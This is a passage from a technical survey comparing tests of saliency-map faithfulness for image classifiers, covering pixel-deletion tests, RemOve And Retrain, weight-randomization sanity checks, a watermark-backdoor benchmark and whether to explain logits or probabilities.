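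A clear map of the first term can also be evidence about the data, if the network is accurate and smooth. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) study classifiers that steer diffusion models, which work on images with added noise. By adding small, rapid oscillations, they construct classifiers whose probabilities are almost perfect but whose gradients are badly wrong. They also prove that accurate probabilities guarantee accurate gradients if the classifier is smooth. If the probabilities have a KL divergence error of ε², the average squared error of the gradient is at most about d·ε, where d is the number of pixel values. *DiffRatio* (2025) similarly notes that, for classifiers that separate real images from generated ones, correct log-odds do not ensure correct gradients without a condition on how regular the gradients are.

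No such guarantee can exist for a single logit, because accurate probabilities do not constrain g. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners who cannot avoid logit gradients to use only score-matched or gradient-penalised networks, whose gradients are better estimates of the gradient of the data's density. This is sensible for someone who wants to know what images of a class look like, but explaining why the network chose the class should be done by mapping the log-probability or the log-odds, even if the result looks less like the object.

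## Whether any test can show which map is faithful

A faithful map may look less like the object than an unfaithful one, so nobody can choose between maps by eye. In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to devise a perfect evaluation and spent much of their time inspecting maps, which they admitted was subjective and open to cherry-picking. Researchers have also tried to compare maps by deleting pixels, retraining networks, scrambling weights, or planting a pattern they know the network relies on.

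### Deleting pixels

A deletion test removes pixels in the order a map ranks them and records how the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues ran one on Inception with 150 random ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the 5,000 top-ranked pixels, about a tenth of each image, in 50 steps of 100. After each step they measured how far the class probability had fallen from its starting value and averaged the falls so far, so a map scored higher if the probability fell early. For example, if the probability starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 over three steps, the falls are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and their average is 0.4. If it drops to 0.2 at the first step and stays there, the average is 0.7.

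Integrated gradients produced a clearly larger fall than the gradient at the image. This supports the view that saturation hides important pixels, but the test also suits integrated gradients. Blacking out a pixel moves it all the way to the reference input, a change of the size that contributions describe and derivatives do not. The score 1 − exp(−5·x1) + 0.1·x2, at x1 = x2 = 1, shows how much this matters:

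| Test | Fall in score from x1 | Fall in score from x2 | Map with the correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the pixel by 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | Gradient |
| Set the pixel to 0 | 0.993 | 0.1 | Integrated gradients |

Both maps are correct, and the size of the change decides which one wins.

Sundararajan and colleagues also pointed out that the damaged images are often unnatural, so the score may fall because the network has never seen anything like them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet image with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The images still contained most of the information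 needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it. In an ordinary deletion test, a map can therefore score well because removing its pixels leaves a confusing image, whether or not the network relied on those pixels.

### Which output to record

The result of a deletion test also depends on which output the tester records. Srinivas and Fleuret object to recording the logit, because a classifier's logits also define an implicit density model of its images. If x̂ is the damaged version of image x, then

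z_c(x) − z_c(x̂) = log p(x | c) − log p(x̂ | c)

The fall in the logit measures how much less typical of the class the image has become under that model. This change does not necessarily affect the choice between classes. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the probability or the accuracy instead.

The network with two dog breeds shows the difference. Its logits were z_A = 2a + 3c and z_B = b + 3c, where c is fur, and all three features equal 1:

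| Feature deleted | Fall in the logit of A | Probability of A after deletion (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
| a, typical of breed A | 2 | 0.269 |
| b, typical of breed B | 0 | 0.881 |
| c, fur | 3 | 0.731 |

The logit's gradient ranks fur first, and so does a deletion test that records the logit. The test appears to confirm the map because both contain the same error. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit could change the test's outcome without changing any prediction.

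Probabilities are safer, but they may barely change when the network is nearly certain, as with the reflex camera. The log-odds of the class against all the others avoid both problems.

### Retraining after the pixels are gone

Hooker and colleagues' solution to the problem of unnatural images is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It tests a method in four steps:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
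2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map was at finding informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. They trained five ResNet-50 networks for each ranking and level of removal. The controls were a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

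| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | No better than a random ranking |
| SmoothGrad | Worse than the single map it averages |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | Far better than random and than the single map |

The pattern held on all three collections. It counts against integrated gradients and against the view that fluctuation is noise to average away. SmoothGrad removes fluctuation and did worse, while the squared version and VarGrad keep it and did much better. This may be because the derivative fluctuates most where an image is informative, but signs may also play a part. In Hooker and colleagues' formulas, the gradient and SmoothGrad keep their signs, so a pixel with a large negative derivative ranks last, whereas squares and variances rank pixels by size alone.

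ROAR tests a network's maps by measuring the accuracy of a different network, so it is also unclear how much the test reveals about the original one. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information.

They checked their method on artificial data with 16 features, but that example also shows what retraining can hide. Each data point was

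x = u·z/10 + v·η + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of u are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. The number η is interference that affects all 16 features, and ε is independent noise. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative features first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy held until they began to remove the informative features. They concluded that retraining had correctly shown the ranking to be bad.

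But the original model did use those 12 features. The best linear weights are proportional to

u − v·(v·u)/(|v|² + 0.01)

so even a feature with a zero in u generally gets a nonzero weight. The model uses such features to subtract the interference, much as the network in an earlier example subtracted the brightness of the background. Removing them therefore damages this model, and the quick fall in accuracy was a correct result. The retrained model could do without them because the four remaining features are enough to cancel η. ROAR measures which information a new network cannot replace, which is closer to a question about the data than about the original network.

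Even a perfect map can do badly in a test that removes the pixels it marks and trains a new network on the altered images. If the map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a grey hole in the shape of a bird, and the new network can learn to recognise birds by the hole.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another problem, a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a variant that avoids retraining. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If the removed pixels form a chequerboard, a network can estimate each one from its neighbours, but it cannot do this for a solid patch of the same area. Blurring a finished map turns scattered pixels into patches, so it may improve the map's score in these tests without adding any information about the network.

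This bias could have affected the results of *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with eight methods. Integrated gradients did poorly despite the axioms they satisfy, while Grad-CAM, whose maps are soft patches, was among the best. But blur cannot explain every result, because SmoothGrad did worse than raw gradients in the tests by Hooker and colleagues, even though its maps are usually less speckled.

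### Scrambling the weights

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes once all the weights are random cannot explain what the network learned.

| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
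|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs are scrambled, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation) | Hardly changes |

The results for guided backpropagation agree with Nie and colleagues' proof that the method partly redraws the image. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the maps that changed least also looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data.

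The outline remains in the third row because these methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1:

| | Derivatives | Derivative times pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1, −2, 1, −1 | 0, −0.2, 0.8, −1 |
| Random network | −1, 1, −2, 1 | 0, 0.1, −1.6, 1 |

If we ignore the signs, both maps are dark where the photograph is dark and bright where it is bright, with a rank correlation of 0.8, but the correlation is −1 when the signs are included. In Inception v3, the signed correlation for integrated gradients fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, although the map still showed a recognisable bird. So integrated gradients do depend on the weights, but a reader who sees only brightness could miss the change.

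Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave substantially different maps for these networks than for a normally trained one. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, so a reader might have thought that the network had recognised it.

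A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for debugging a network in the tested setting, but passing them does little to show that a method's maps are faithful. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and print the numbers as a map. Its maps would change completely with the weights but explain nothing. Randomizing the weights also cannot reveal an arbitrary function added to every logit. If someone had used such a function to put a teapot in a network's logit maps, the randomization would scramble the teapot too, and the gradient would pass the test.

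Gupta and Arora show that a simple filter can be enough to pass the test. In their method, the classes compete for each pixel. In a random network, every class is equally likely to win, so with 1,000 classes only one or two pixels in a thousand would stay by chance. When they reinitialised any layer of VGG-19, the map became almost blank, so the method passed. This shows that the filter nearly empties the maps of random networks, but not that the pixels it keeps in a trained network are the ones that matter.

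Whether a method fails can also depend on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and an edge detector may mark the same pixels for different reasons. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object and trained separate networks for different tasks, such as naming a digit or a shape in the same image. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so the paper found no reason in such tests to prefer either method.

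This is consistent with the finding of Sixt and colleagues that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class. A network trained only on digits can discard the shapes in its early layers, and guided backpropagation shows what those layers keep. Its maps can therefore differ between networks trained on different tasks, even if they barely differ between the classes of one network.

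### Planting a pattern the network must use

These tests lack a correct map for comparison. Brocki and Chung got around this by training a network to detect a black square, so they knew which pixels it needed. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, built a larger test on the same idea, using *backdoors*. A backdoor is a pattern that someone has trained a network to obey, so that any image containing it goes to a chosen class. Their test works as follows:

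1. Add a faint watermark to some training images, label those images with the chosen class, and train a network on the whole collection.
2. Add the watermark to a test image, so that the network assigns it to the chosen class.
3. Make a map that explains this class.
4. Replace the top-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean image.
5. Check whether the network still assigns the image to the chosen class.

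If the map has found the watermark, step 4 removes it and the network returns to its original answer. Yang and colleagues also measured *trigger recall*, the share of the watermark's pixels that are among the top-ranked pixels. On CIFAR-10, a half-visible watermark triggered the backdoor on every test image. The network still classified 92.8 per cent of clean images correctly, against 94.3 per cent for a network without a backdoor.

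The repaired image mixes two versions of one photograph, so it looks much more natural than an image with blacked-out regions. The positions of the replaced pixels also reveal little, because those pixels contain ordinary parts of the clean image. The test does not require retraining the network being explained.

No method was best overall. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10. Methods that integrate along a path did best on a collection of traffic signs and gave the most consistent results across the three collections. Both groups generally did better than the two methods based on activation maps, Grad-CAM and FullGrad. SmoothGrad was among the best at locating the watermark, although ROAR had ranked it below a single gradient map. Yang and colleagues used absolute values for gradient methods because this consistently improved their results, which supports the suspicion that the signs of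 the values affected the ROAR ranking.

A watermark is also a simpler clue than the ones a network uses to recognise a dog, so a method that finds the watermark may miss those clues. Trigger recall can also penalise an accurate map. If the network needs only one corner of the watermark, a faithful map marks only that corner, which lowers its recall. Step 5 is fairer in this case because restoring the corner is enough to change the network's answer back.

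### Logits and probabilities in the backdoor test

Yang and colleagues ran each method on both the logits and the probabilities. Activation-map methods tended to do better with probabilities, and path methods with logits. Gradient methods varied, although logits helped them locate the watermark. Lerma and Lucas gave nearly the opposite advice, recommending probabilities for integrated gradients and making an exception for methods like Grad-CAM.

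The Grad-CAM results are easier to explain. A map based on the probability compares the class with the other classes, and the watermark distinguishes one class from the rest.

For path methods, sampling may explain the difference. Suppose the log-odds rise steadily from −20 at the black image to 20 at the photograph. The probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9 while the log-odds go from about −2.2 to 2.2, which is 11 per cent of the path. Only five or six of 50 steps fall in that stretch, and they determine most of the map when the score is the probability, whereas steps along the whole path count when it is the logit. More steps might therefore narrow the difference, but Yang and colleagues do not report testing this.

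The difference between the two outputs shrank as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues suggest that softmax spreads the probability more evenly when there are more classes, but that is hard to square with networks that are nearly certain of their answers. Alternatively, when there are many rival classes, the maps that a probability gradient subtracts may largely cancel out. This would leave something close to the plain logit map, as Eriksson and colleagues saw in images with one dominant class. The three collections also differ in image size, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

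Using the same output for the map and for the measurement could bias a test. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the effect of the repair in both logits and probabilities, and the output that worked better for each method was the same under both measurements. They also tried Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, which did about as well as the better of the two outputs for path methods and FullGrad, but not for Grad-CAM or gradient methods.

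One weakness of the evidence is that Yang and colleagues show the differences only in charts. Another is that their descriptions of the later comparisons conflict, with path methods explaining logits in the main text but probabilities in an appendix on settings. This conflict has less effect on the direct comparison of the two outputs, but it makes the overall ranking of methods harder to interpret.

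The benchmark results also do not refute the objection to logits, because training had probably left the networks with little variation common to all the logits. They show that logits can work well for path methods in such networks, but not that logit maps are reliable in general.

### Equal scores and different maps

Two maps can pass a test equally well and still highlight different inputs. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compared the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that plan delivery routes rather than process images. The deletion test altered the customer that each map ranked highest and checked whether the network chose a different next stop. The choice changed in roughly half the cases, and the average rates for the three methods were within 2 percentage points of each other.

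But the methods differed on which kinds of information mattered. For one type of network, the gradient assigned about 60 per cent of the attribution to capacity and demand. Integrated gradients assigned its largest share, more than 40 per cent, to time windows, and DeepLIFT assigned its largest share to the current state of the route.

This is partly because the test alters whole customers, each with several properties. If two maps highlight the same customer, one for the order size and the other for the delivery time, the test gives them the same score. Altering one property at a time could distinguish them. Similarly, a deletion test that removes large patches of a photograph cannot distinguish maps that disagree only about pixels within a patch.

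Different tests can also favour different methods. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested networks that assign a class to every pixel of a photograph. They measured the average probability of the class inside the object, as Srinivas and Fleuret would recommend.

| Test | Best method |
|---|---|
| Replace the top-ranked fifth of the object's pixels with an average value | Masking squares of the image |
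| Start from an average image and restore those pixels | Grad-CAM adapted to segmentation |
| Change the image slightly and compare the maps | Gradient times activation, position by position |

The masking method has an advantage on the first test because it makes its map by covering parts of the image and measuring the fall in the same probability that the test measures. Sakib and colleagues found that restoring pixels tends to favour broad maps, and they advise against ranking methods by that test alone. Their own method, which combines masking with gradients, beat the position-by-position gradient method on the first test in all 17 runs, but they report no significance tests.

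The search methods of Gu and colleagues go further and optimise the test itself. If S is a set of image regions and x_S is the image with everything else hidden, they look for sets that maximise

f(x_S), or a weighted average of f(x_S) and 1 − f(x with S hidden)

where f is the probability of the answer. An insertion test averages the first quantity as regions return to the image, and a deletion test records the fall measured by the second. Gu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the search directly optimises quantities that they associate with faithfulness. In one of their examples, a better starting set raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. The model was the same in both cases, so the gain shows that the search found a better answer to the test. Independent evidence that the model relies on those regions has to come from a different test.

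### Which disputes a test can settle

A test can settle a dispute when the two sides predict different results. If a method explains why a network chose one class over another, as some claim, then its map should change when we ask about the other class. Guided backpropagation and RectGrad failed that test on ImageNet, so the claim is false for them on the networks tested, regardless of any argument about saturation or noise. Planted patterns can settle whether a method finds a particular clue that the network is known to use.

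The dispute between gradients and integrated gradients is different, because the result of a test can depend on how far the tester chooses to change the pixels. Each map can still be checked against its own standard. A gradient map should predict the effect of a tiny change, and the contributions in an integrated gradients map should add up to the difference in output score between the input and the stated reference input. A failure would indicate a programming error or too few steps along the path between those inputs, but it would not help a user decide which of the two quantities to ask for.

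Experiments can also show whether bright specks in the background matter for changes of a given size. One could change those pixels by an amount too small to see, then by a larger amount, and each time compare the effect on the log-odds with the effect of changing the same number of pixels on the object. If the specks matter only for the smaller change, Smilkov and colleagues are right that the raw map is a poor guide to larger changes, but defenders of the raw gradient are also right that the network responds to those pixels.

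The softmax formula implies that a logit map can change while every prediction stays the same, so no benchmark is needed to show this. Benchmarks can measure how often it causes trouble in practice, but only if they record probabilities or log-odds and include networks whose logits share a large common term.
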